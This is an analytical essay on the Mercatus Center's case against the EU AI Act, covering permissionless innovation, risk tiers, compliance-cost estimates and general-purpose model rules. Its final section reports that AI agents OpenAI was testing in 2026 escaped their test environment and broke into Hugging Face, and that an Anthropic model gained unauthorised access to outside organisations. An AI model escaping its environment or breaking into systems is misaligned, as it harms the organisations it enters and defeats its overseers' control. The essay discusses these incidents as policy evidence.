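# The Mercatus Center's criticism of the EU AI Act and the Brussels effect

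## Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle before the AI Act, 2014–2020

The Mercatus Center is a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia that promotes market-oriented policy. Since 2021, several of its scholars have argued that the European Union's AI Act puts precaution before innovation and that the United States should not copy it. The centre is funded by donations. In an undated statement, it says 58% of the money comes from foundations, 40% from individuals and 2% from businesses, with none from the university or any government. Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*, a profile based on tax filings, counts $259.0 million in grants between 2021 and 2024, including $210.9 million from the George Mason University Foundation, a separate charity that supports the university. The foundation also manages the finances of another George Mason body, the Global Antitrust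 Institute, which has its own donors, so the filings may not show who first gave the money. SourceWatch's *Mercatus Center* quotes the centre as crediting the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation with "critical funding" for its move to George Mason. Mercatus research papers carry a notice that the views in them are the authors' and not official positions of the centre or the university.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It regulates uses of AI according to their risk, banning a few, requiring only disclosure for some and leaving most largely unregulated. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applications, must meet duties on data, documentation, human oversight and quality management, and must complete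 a check called a conformity assessment before sale. A law agreed in 2026 postpones some of these duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as large language models.

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. The term comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's law review article *The Brussels Effect* (2012). According to Columbia Law School's summary of the article, EU rules spread through the market, without treaties or threats of sanctions. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and if a second version for everyone else would cost more to build and maintain than it would save, the company sells the European version everywhere. This is the de facto form of the effect; in the de jure form, other legislatures copy the rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied the theory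 to the proposed AI Act. They list conditions that favour the de facto form: a large market with many multinational sellers, stricter rules than elsewhere, a capable regulator, customers who stay when compliance raises the price, and a high cost of keeping two versions. They tentatively expected both forms for parts of the Act, but thought China was more likely than the United States to copy its text.

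### The default and its exceptions

The Mercatus criticism of the Act grew out of an older doctrine. Adam Thierer, then a senior research fellow at the centre, set it out in a 2014 book, *Permissionless Innovation*, which he revised two years later. (He has since moved to the R Street Institute, another think tank, according to his own list of writings.) The book starts from what he calls the permission question, which is whether the makers of a new technology must get officials' approval before they release it. Thierer (2016) describes two answers. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, an innovation is held back until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm to individuals, groups, cultural norms or existing laws. Under permissionless innovation, people can experiment by default unless someone makes "a compelling case" that the invention will bring serious harm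 to society, and any other problems can be addressed when they arise.

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) applied the doctrine of permissionless innovation to AI. Andrea Castillo O'Sullivan managed the centre's technology policy programme, and Raymond Russell was an undergraduate who had held a fellowship there. The White House had asked the public for comments on AI in 2016, and the three writers thought too many of the responses called for precaution. They argued that innovation "should be innocent until proven guilty" and that opponents of a technology should have to prove the harms they allege.

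The precautionary principle has stricter and weaker versions. A rule that required proof that a piece of software will never harm anyone would ban all software, because nobody can prove that. Defenders of precaution usually want something weaker. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, which presents a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, describes precaution as anticipatory action before full certainty and criticizes some American and British policymakers for treating any such caution as luddism. In a 2017 Technology Liberation Front blog post, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, Thierer conceded that the principle "is not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest".

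Thierer's own default has exceptions too. He notes that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he would accept at least a light form of precaution where a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He thinks precaution generally makes no sense for harms that are improbable, psychic, distant, reversible or trivial. The 2017 paper repeats the five conditions in a footnote and joins them with "and". Read literally, this means a harm must meet all five, which excludes nearly everything people fear from AI. The harm from biased hiring software is neither physical nor catastrophic in this sense. Losing control of a future AI system would be catastrophic, but nobody in 2017 could have shown that it was immediate or highly probable.

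The paper's main text is looser than the footnote. Thierer and colleagues ask policymakers to distinguish between AI applications, exempting the harmless ones and studying those that pose direct risks to health or safety. This is close to the premise of the Act's risk tiers. They also accept that predictive policing and sentencing software may need more public oversight, because the state uses it and not because the software itself is special.

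For most other problems they prefer remedies that come after the fact. Under tort law, the law of compensation for injury, a firm needs no permission to sell a risky product but pays for the damage if a court finds it liable. Contract law holds companies to their promises. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against a practice as "unfair" if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. "Soft law", meaning codes of conduct, technical standards and official guidance that are not legally binding, supplements these remedies. The 2017 paper cites safety requirements for personal care robots, which the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2014, and a British guide to robot ethics from 2016. They admit that under soft law an agency can use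 informal threats to get what no legislature has authorised. They put new legislation ninth on their ten-point checklist, as "targeted, limited legal measures for truly hard problems".

The checklist's reliance on remedies after the fact is in tension with its fourth point, which calls for retaining and expanding the immunity of intermediaries for what third parties do with their services. Such remedies work only if somebody is liable. The authors are also uneasy about some enforcement of existing laws. A 2014 White House report urged agencies to investigate discriminatory uses of big data, and the authors warned of a chilling effect on AI unless the agencies kept to clear and precise violations.

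### The American precedent

The evidence for the doctrine is mostly historical. In the late 1960s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, began a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) describes three rounds. The first tried to separate the computers that ran the telephone network from those that processed data at the ends of the lines. The second classified services instead of machines, separating "basic" transmission from the "enhanced" services that firms built on top of it. The third kept that distinction but changed how the FCC applied it. In a 2021 essay on AI policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, Thierer calls the result a sort of policy firewall between basic services, which stayed under tight control as regulated monopolies,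 and computer services, which grew up in a relatively free market.

US policy gave internet businesses more freedom in the 1990s. In 1982, a student handbook from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had warned that commercial email over the internet's predecessor was illegal. The Clinton administration opened the network to business in the mid-1990s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 kept most telephone and broadcasting rules from applying to the internet, and its Section 230 shielded online platforms from most liability for users' posts. In 1997 the administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* declared that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions.

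Federal policy on AI followed this approach. An Obama administration report of October 2016 relayed expert commenters' view that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". In January 2020 the Trump White House told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Federal policy on driverless cars over the same years consisted largely of guidance documents with version numbers, which had reached 4.0 by January 2020.

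Thierer and colleagues contrast the United States with Europe, where the Data Protection Directive of 1995 restricted the collection and use of personal data. They say it largely stymied the advertising-based business models behind Google and Facebook. They report that in 2015, 11 of the 20 leading internet companies were American and none came from the EU. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of regulation. Thierer and colleagues themselves attribute much of the gap to culture, especially attitudes to risk and business failure. The other nine companies were Chinese, Japanese and South Korean, and the paper does not discuss whether those countries had followed the American policy.

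The Consumer Federation of America's *Pragmatic, Progressive* (2020) offers a rival reading of the American half of the story. It places the Computer Inquiries under the heading of opening the telephone network, and credits an "entrepreneurial state" along with the entrepreneurs. This reading fits Thierer's own description of the firewall. Data companies needed no licence from the FCC, but they did need telephone lines, and the FCC required the telephone companies to carry their traffic. The data companies' freedom therefore depended on regulation of the telephone companies. Congress let platforms launch without approval, and through Section 230 it also shielded them from many of the lawsuits that might have followed. The early internet is therefore a poor test of the rule "launch first, pay for damage later", at least for users' content.

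### A résumé screener under each default

Suppose a vendor builds a tool that screens job applications and passes 30 of every 100 men to the next round, but only 18 of every 100 equally qualified women, and nobody has noticed the gap. If 10,000 such women apply in a year, 1,200 fewer of them advance than would have at the men's rate.

Under the permissionless default, a vendor of hiring software does not have to prove anything about it before the first sale. If women pass its screening at a lower rate than men, the gap harms applicants until somebody challenges it, and the challenger carries the burden of proof. A rejected applicant must first discover that software turned her down, then obtain pass rates that only the employer and the vendor have, and then show that the tool screens out women disproportionately. American employment-discrimination law makes the employer justify the tool as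 job-related only after she has shown this. An agency can bring the case instead, but it also acts after the harm has occurred.

A strict precautionary default would require the vendor to show in advance that the tool will harm no one, which is impossible because any screening tool rejects some good candidates. The AI Act follows a milder version. Before selling the tool, the vendor has to examine its data, document the system, provide for human oversight and check the result against the Act's requirements. Competent testing then would probably expose the 12-point gap before anyone lost an interview because of it.

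The earlier check causes delay, which can also harm people. If the corrected tool treats women better than the recruiters it replaces, every month of paperwork leaves some women with the worse recruiters. They will not know what they missed, and they have no one to sue. Thierer relies heavily on this kind of loss in his argument, drawing on the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and unseen effects of a policy.

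### Harms that courts repair badly

The case for precaution is strongest for harms that cannot be undone, such as death, which a court can compensate with money but not reverse. Other harms are reversible in principle but rarely reach a court, because each victim loses little, does not know the cause, or would spend more on a lawyer than she could win. The threat of liability is supposed to keep firms careful when nobody checks them beforehand, but it is weak for harms like these. The 2017 paper itself recounts an example, in which Latanya Sweeney of Harvard found that searches for typically African-American names brought up advertisements suggesting a criminal record, even for people who had none. Someone who lost a job or a flat that way would be unlikely ever to find out. Precaution need not replace the weighing of costs, and Alan Randall's book on the precautionary principle gives it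 a defined place within ordinary risk management.

Thierer and colleagues respond that existing laws on privacy and discrimination may already cover many of the problems. They argue that firms want accurate algorithms because accuracy earns money and competitors will exploit their mistakes. They also say an algorithm should be compared with the person it replaces, and quote the law professor Anupam Chander's remark that "the ultimate black box is the human mind". In their view, an agency with power to audit algorithms would be another opaque authority, which industry might capture. Its inspectors may also learn little from reading the code of a system trained on data.

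It is fair to demand a comparison with human recruiters, and an auditor who ignored it could do real damage. The profit motive is less reassuring, because it corrects only errors that cost the customer money, and an employer with plenty of good applicants may lose nothing by turning away the 1,200 women. Code that is too opaque for an inspector to understand will also be too opaque for an applicant's lawyer. Either of them would do better to test the tool's output, and an inspector could do so before anyone was harmed.

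The paper uses driverless cars to address the problem of irreversible harm. It cites a 2016 Mercatus filing, which projected that a regulatory delay of 5% would lead to an additional 15,500 deaths over 31 years, and a delay of 25% to an additional 112,400 over 40 years. Those deaths would be as irreversible as any that a faulty car might cause, so irreversibility alone is not enough reason to wait. However, the projection assumes that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, which is one of the things that testing before release would be meant to check.

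### How much evidence is enough

The "compelling case" test assigns the burden of proof but does not define how heavy it is. The 2017 paper sets no probability above which a harm counts as "highly probable", and gives no rule for weighing a smaller chance against a larger loss. It also does not specify whether laboratory tests or experience with similar products would be enough evidence, or whether people must first be hurt. This last gap matters a lot for a new technology, because most evidence of harm comes from use. Thierer accepts that people may be hurt before the test is met, because he thinks societies learn by trial and error.

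His book offers benefit-cost analysis as the way to decide particular cases, but this can contradict the five-condition test for exceptions. For example, a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion. A rule that removed the risk for $200 million would pass a benefit-cost test, since its expected benefit would be five times its cost. But it would fail the five-condition test because a 1% chance is not highly probable.

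In his 2017 post for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer wrote that neither camp had a widely shared definition of "technological harm", and without one, two people can agree on every fact about a product and still disagree about whether the case against it is compelling. Two regulators could follow the 2017 paper in good faith and reach different decisions about the résumé screener. One, applying the footnote's five conditions, would leave it on the market even after seeing the 12-point gap. The other could cite the main text, which allows more regulatory attention where AI creates "substantial risks to public welfare", and write a rule.

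## Objections to the 2021 proposal: risk tiers, prior checks and compliance costs, 2021–2022

Adam Thierer, then at Mercatus, criticized the European Commission's proposed AI Act within two weeks of its publication in April 2021. The dispute that followed was largely about how many AI systems the law would cover, who would check them and what the checks would cost.

### The tiers and the prior check

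The proposal had four risk tiers. It banned practices such as social scoring by public authorities, and for systems such as chatbots it only required that users be told they were dealing with AI. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, counts five tiers in the final law because legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety part of a product, that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, public benefits, policing and border control. In education, for instance, software that decides who gets a university place is high-risk, but timetabling software is not. The Commission can add uses to the list but not new areas.

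Software that screens job applications is on the high-risk list. Before the first sale, its vendor must set up a process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and rights, and check the training data for errors and gaps. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, test accuracy and security, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The vendor must give the employer who buys the tool instructions that state its limits. It also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reports, and named people responsible for them. The tool must then go through a conformity assessment, and the vendor must keep monitoring its performance after the sale.

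Who carries out the assessment depends on the system. As Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring software, assess themselves. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they follow published technical standards. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the procedure prescribed by that product's safety law, which involves an outside body.

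The 2021 proposal already relied on self-assessment, but it treated every listed use as high-risk. Under the final Act, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that decision and register the system, but nobody reviews the decision beforehand. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which probably rules out most résumé screeners. Legislators also softened the proposal's requirement that training data be free of errors by adding "to the best extent possible". They also required public bodies and some private firms to assess effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

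### "Guilty until proven innocent"

In a May 2021 column for The Hill, *A global clash of visions*, Thierer wrote that the EU's approach made innovations "basically guilty until proven innocent". The Mercatus Center lists the column on its website as expert commentary. He credited America's dominance of the internet to light regulation, openness to immigrants and the venture capital that both policies attracted. He called this mechanism "innovation arbitrage", in which talent and money move to whichever country gets its rules right. He predicted that Europe's plans would more likely bring stagnation.

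The phrase about guilt fits some systems better than others. A company that makes diagnostic software for hospitals may need a certificate from an outside body before it can sell. The résumé vendor needs no one's approval, but it has to assemble its evidence in advance, and an official may inspect the file later. Thierer's objection in principle still applies, because the vendor bears the burden of proof before anyone has shown harm. But self-assessment is much less burdensome than the "complex permitting processes" he described, and most AI systems would not have to do it.

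In July 2022 he returned to the subject in another column for The Hill, *Why is the US following the EU's lead on artificial intelligence*. His main evidence was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data-protection law that took effect in 2018. He quoted two studies that linked it to lost innovation and more concentrated markets. He also noted that private investors put $4 billion into European AI startups in 2020, compared with $36 billion in the United States and $25 billion in China.

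Thierer also cited firms' own fears. In 2022 Coadec, a British lobby group for startups, surveyed its members and found that 76% expected harm to their business model, or its collapse, if Britain followed the EU in making AI developers liable. Mislav Malenica, the founder of Mindsmiths, told a forum that under the Act "basically we won't be able to get funding here". This evidence shows how founders saw the proposal, and investors may well share their fears. But it comes from people with an interest in lighter rules, and it is about a draft that legislators later changed.

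Thierer (2022) said that the July column came from a much longer chapter in a forthcoming book, and that he also planned to turn the chapter into a separate paper. A list of his AI writings that he posted in August did not yet include that paper. The figures in the columns come from other people's studies, but the columns omit the conditions given in those studies.

### The price of a quality management system

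According to Thierer's July column, "the EU itself" said that just setting up the required quality management system would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000, plus $71,400 a year. The figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The Commission ordered the study, but it carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views. The study's figures are in euros, but this hardly matters because a euro was worth about a dollar that July.

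The estimate comes from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health-software expert at the electronics company Philips. He described a company of 100 employees that launches one medical device and has no quality management system. Setting one up accounts for only €80,100 to €160,100 of the total. The rest pays for staff training, an information-security system, outside audits of both systems, and the documentation and review of the product. At a workshop, six of the 11 survey respondents thought his estimates were the most realistic.

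Most listed uses do not need the outside audits. Without the auditors' fees, the upfront cost falls to between €124,900 and €224,900, and the yearly cost falls to €62,400, the salary of one full-time employee. These figures are closer to what a résumé vendor starting from nothing would pay, if Cobbaert's other numbers hold outside medicine.

The Commission replied that such a vendor is rare. An official told Tech Monitor that most of the companies concerned already have quality systems because of product-safety law, and so would incur no additional costs. Renda and colleagues, however, estimate that a company that only has to upgrade its system would still pay €117,750 to €174,800 upfront, mainly for audits and information security. The claim that companies already have quality systems is plausible for makers of medical devices, but less so for a startup that sells hiring software, since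 no product-safety law has required it to build one.

### Where the 17% and the €31 billion come from

Renda and colleagues separately estimated the cost of meeting the technical requirements for an AI system assumed to cost €170,000 to develop. Complying would take 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, another fifth of a full-time employee's time, €5,000 of security testing and €500 of extra data. The total is €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

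The 17% could be too low or too high. Most experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. At double that wage, the same work would cost about €53,000, or 31%. The estimate also excludes external legal advice and the conformity assessment. Having an outside body check a single product would add €16,800 to €23,000. On the other hand, the 17% assumes that a firm does none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to bring the figure down to 11% by 2025. They assumed this saving rather than measuring it, supposing that the best-prepared industry would avoid half the cost and ranking the others by how heavily they used data.

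The Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, used the 17% to estimate a total cost for the whole economy. Its analyst Mueller also predicted in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021) that AI investment would fall by almost a fifth. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had applied the cost to all AI spending, when the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and had not accounted for what firms already did.

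The study's tables support CEPS. Their highest projection for the EU, with every AI system regulated and nothing deducted for existing practice, adds up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. With 10% of systems regulated and existing practice deducted, the total is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments. All these figures are based on the law applying from 2022, but no high-risk duty had taken effect by the end of 2025.

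Mueller defended his estimate by saying that the high-risk sectors make up 35% of the European economy. But the Act regulates particular uses within a sector, and most software in a hospital or a bank is not on its list of high-risk uses. Even if the 35% share is accepted, it reduces €31.3 billion to about €11 billion.

He made a stronger argument about existing practice, telling Tech Monitor that if firms already did what the law requires, that would undermine the case for it. The Commission's spokesperson replied that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Both have a point, but the Commission cannot claim both low costs and large benefits from the same firm. The law costs a company little if it already tests its product properly, but it also protects few extra people in that case. Most of the benefits and costs come from making careless companies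 comply.

The 10% in the lower estimate is an assumption too. The Commission expected between 5% and 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The €2.4 billion estimate would fall to €1.2 billion at 5% and rise to €3.6 billion at 15%. Renda and colleagues said the true share was unknown because it would depend on the final definition and on how many developers avoided regulated uses. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, still wrote that such uses "are expected to be" a small minority.

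The larger estimate is still used, however, and appears in the title of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The article also cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry body, which put one company's operating costs under the Act at €300,000 a year, about four times Cobbaert's yearly figure.

### Small firms and large ones

Compliance can be expensive for a particular company even when the economy-wide total is modest. Renda and colleagues treat about half of most one-off costs as fixed and assume the rest rises with the number of staff, up to 100 employees. The table applies their method to firms without a quality system that launch one product with outside audits. The revenues are illustrative, as is the assumption that a large firm pays ten times as much as a firm with 100 employees.

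| Illustrative firm | Cost in the first year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 employees, €1 million revenue | €177,000–€252,000 | 18–25% |
| 100 employees, €10 million revenue | €264,400–€401,450 | 2.6–4.0% |
| Large firm, €1 billion revenue | €2.6 million–€4.0 million | 0.26–0.40% |

Thierer's claim that smaller operators would struggle with these costs therefore holds for a small developer of high-risk software. An established company that had already paid them for one product would also have an advantage, because a second product would add only €13,000 to €37,500 in documentation and review. Some of the small developers whom Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid regulated uses.

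In his press release, Mueller wrongly assigned developers' compliance costs to businesses that use high-risk systems. He said that a typical small or mid-sized enterprise that "deploys" such a system would face costs of up to €400,000, which would take about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. A shop that buys a certified hiring tool pays for compliance only through the tool's price, and has much lighter duties of its own.

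The share is smaller still for the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital cost of building one. It assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a second outside evaluation after a failed first attempt.

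### Do the tiers follow risk?

A risk-based law should put its heaviest duties where harm is most likely or most serious. The Act does this only roughly, because it classifies systems by a list of uses rather than case by case. Meyers calls the categories crude and points out that all AI that evaluates learning outcomes is high-risk, even where it could do much good. Software that only finds duplicate records can fall under a listed use, and its provider then has to document why it should be exempt. A health app that does not count as a medical device may avoid the high-risk duties even though it can mislead patients. The list also takes little account of benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh a remaining risk, but it is unclear whether a provider can make the same argument under the AI Act.

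Smuha makes the opposite criticism, that the Act protects people too weakly. Providers identify the risks of their own systems, judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and in most cases certify their own compliance. The people at risk might judge differently, and Smuha thinks they have too little oversight or redress to rely on. Kaminski and Selbst report that self-certification is a main complaint among scholars and activists.

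The two criticisms are compatible, since a list can include harmless software and still let the makers of the dangerous software on it judge their own products. But they conflict on one fact. Thierer's estimate of $193,000 to $330,000 includes fees for outside auditors, while Smuha objects, correctly, that under the law most listed uses involve no outside auditor. Bringing in auditors would answer much of Smuha's objection, but it would also make Thierer's figure more accurate.

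### The GDPR and Europe's lag

Thierer's prediction depends on an analogy because the AI Act had not yet been passed in 2022. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) reviews research on the GDPR. One paper in the review, covering 61 countries, found that companies heavily exposed to European markets saw profits fall by 8% on average and sales by 2% after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while big IT service providers showed no significant decline.

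This supports Thierer's argument about small firms, and it is better evidence than a comparison of Europe with America, which differ in many other ways. It is weaker evidence about innovation, because a new compliance cost lowers profits even if a company invents as much as before. Other research in the review found that some firms moved from radically new products to small improvements and that venture funding fell, but also that demand for privacy technology grew. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen conclude that the findings are mixed.

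The analogy with the GDPR is imperfect because the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, whereas the costly parts of the AI Act apply to a minority of AI developers. But the AI Act may be much more expensive for those developers. Renda and colleagues cite an estimate that a firm of 100 employees would spend €33,000 to €49,500 on GDPR compliance. Cobbaert's upfront figure for the AI Act is four to ten times as high for a firm of that size.

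Thierer argues more broadly that regulation explains why Europe has no Google or Amazon. His investment figures are for 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so they cannot show any effect of the Act. They are also hard to reconcile with innovation arbitrage, because China attracted six times as much money as Europe under a government that he calls techno-authoritarian. In Crunchbase News figures that he reproduced in August 2022, venture investment per person, in startups of every kind, was higher in Estonia than in the United States, and not far below the American level in Sweden. No other European country had half the American level, and most had less than a quarter. The GDPR applies in every EU member state, so it cannot explain why Estonia did so much better than its neighbours.

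Other explanations fit that variation more easily. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point to Europe's fragmented legal systems and smaller venture capital markets. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis* adds a shortage of money for growing companies and the loss of skilled workers to North America and Asia. Meyers, citing Anu Bradford's article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), says factors other than regulation seem to matter much more for Europe's weak growth. Thierer had named immigration and venture capital alongside light regulation in his first column, though he treated the venture capital as partly a result of the other two.

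Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen find the most consistent evidence of harm from uncertain rules, which lead firms, especially small ones, to delay or cut investment. The AI Act could create this kind of uncertainty. Meyers warns that investors may fund a product they expect not to be high-risk, and the Commission may later add its use to the high-risk list. National authorities may also interpret terms such as "appropriate" accuracy differently, as they did with parts of the GDPR.

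## General-purpose models and Europe's revision of the Act, 2023–2026

The 2021 proposal sorted AI into risk tiers by its use, which works badly for a model with no single use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a week before the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its version of the Act. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, later recalled "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical essay that draws on his interview with a Swiss newspaper, legislators added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law because they wanted to pass it before their terms ended in 2024. Mazzini now doubts whether anyone should regulate AI technology as such, so he is hardly neutral. But the Act's structure is consistent with his account, since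 the added chapter has its own test of risk and its own enforcer, separate from the original tiers.

### What model providers must do

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires a provider to get permission before releasing a model, and most open-source models are exempt from the first two.

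The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while one with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 1.08 × 10^25 and exceed it.

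The threshold is easy to apply, but it is based on the computing power used in training rather than how dangerous the model is. A provider can therefore argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a panel of outside experts can prompt such a designation by issuing an alert if a simple majority of the panel's members support it.

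The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against cyberattack. The provider must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.

A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet the duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Signing gives a company limited protection, because following such a code creates no presumption of compliance, as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the law that amended the Act in July, acknowledges. Silicon Continent complains that hundreds of pages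 of non-binding codes, guidelines and templates add ambiguity, and the law's text partly supports this complaint.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. A startup with €20 million in turnover could in theory owe €15 million, or three-quarters of its turnover.

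The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical talks with providers are its "first tool of choice" and that it will use the new powers only when talks are not enough. It also has few staff for this work. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more.

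### Abbott's case for existing law

Shortly after the European Parliament approved the Act, Alden Abbott, a Mercatus scholar and former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, considered whether America should follow Europe. In *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), he answered "no, not at this time". He argued first that general American criminal and civil law already applies to AI. He pointed out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI listed laws on civil rights, privacy, antitrust, labour and health care that agencies could use against abuses. His examples of enforcement were a Justice Department investigation into landlords who allegedly used software to fix rents and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into partnerships between AI companies.

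Both examples were antitrust investigations, not judgments. Existing law fits the rent case well because a price-fixing agreement is illegal whether landlords make it in person or through a shared algorithm. It fits less well where nobody outside the company knows about the harm, or where the law has no established category for it. Europe also has general laws against discrimination, fraud and cartels, so having such laws doesn't settle whether a further rule would be worth its cost.

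Abbott's second argument is that regulation is "the foe of innovation and economic growth". This is too strong as a general claim, because research on Europe's data-protection law is mixed. When he wrote, no part of the AI Act yet applied, so he could only predict its effects. His phrase "not at this time" also leaves room for a new law if new evidence justifies one.

Other Mercatus scholars seem to have written little specifically about the general-purpose rules. Matt Mittelsteadt, a former research fellow, worked on AI regulation, but his Mercatus profile page lists no title about the EU's rules. His briefs and comments deal mostly with American policy, such as critical infrastructure, and recommend regulating AI sector by sector. Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen, also at Mercatus in these years, published much of their commentary in newsletters, blogs and columns, and may have discussed the European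 rules there in passing.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

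Existing law covers part of this. Breaking into computers is a crime, and a company that suffers damage can sue. However, criminal law usually requires intent, which is hard to prove when no employee ordered the attack, and lawsuits depend on the victim knowing whom to sue. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its own role five days later. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the remedies Abbott relies on might have had no defendant, so his claim that existing law is enough is weakest on disclosure. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements.

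The break-in does not meet all five of Adam Thierer's conditions for precaution. The harm was immediate, and such an event can no longer be dismissed as improbable, but the harm was not physical and was far from catastrophic. Whether it was irreversible depends on what the agents took, because a company cannot recall copied data. The break-in comes closer to meeting Thierer's looser test, a "compelling case" that serious harm will follow. Two leading developers lost control of their systems during tests, and a more capable agent could break into a hospital or a power company. An exception for catastrophes would do little to prevent them if regulators could invoke it only after one had happened.

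It is less clear that the AI Act would have helped. OpenAI had signed the code of practice, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks had applied for almost a year, yet the agents escaped. The Commission could not have fined anyone in July because its power to do so began in August.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product's release. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing out of the Act's reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers testing. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One likely reason is that the agents in OpenAI's incident ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. An escape that involved only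 an unreleased model would be easier to classify as research.

The definition of a serious incident creates more uncertainty. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software platform could count as harm to property, but DLA Piper notes that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all.

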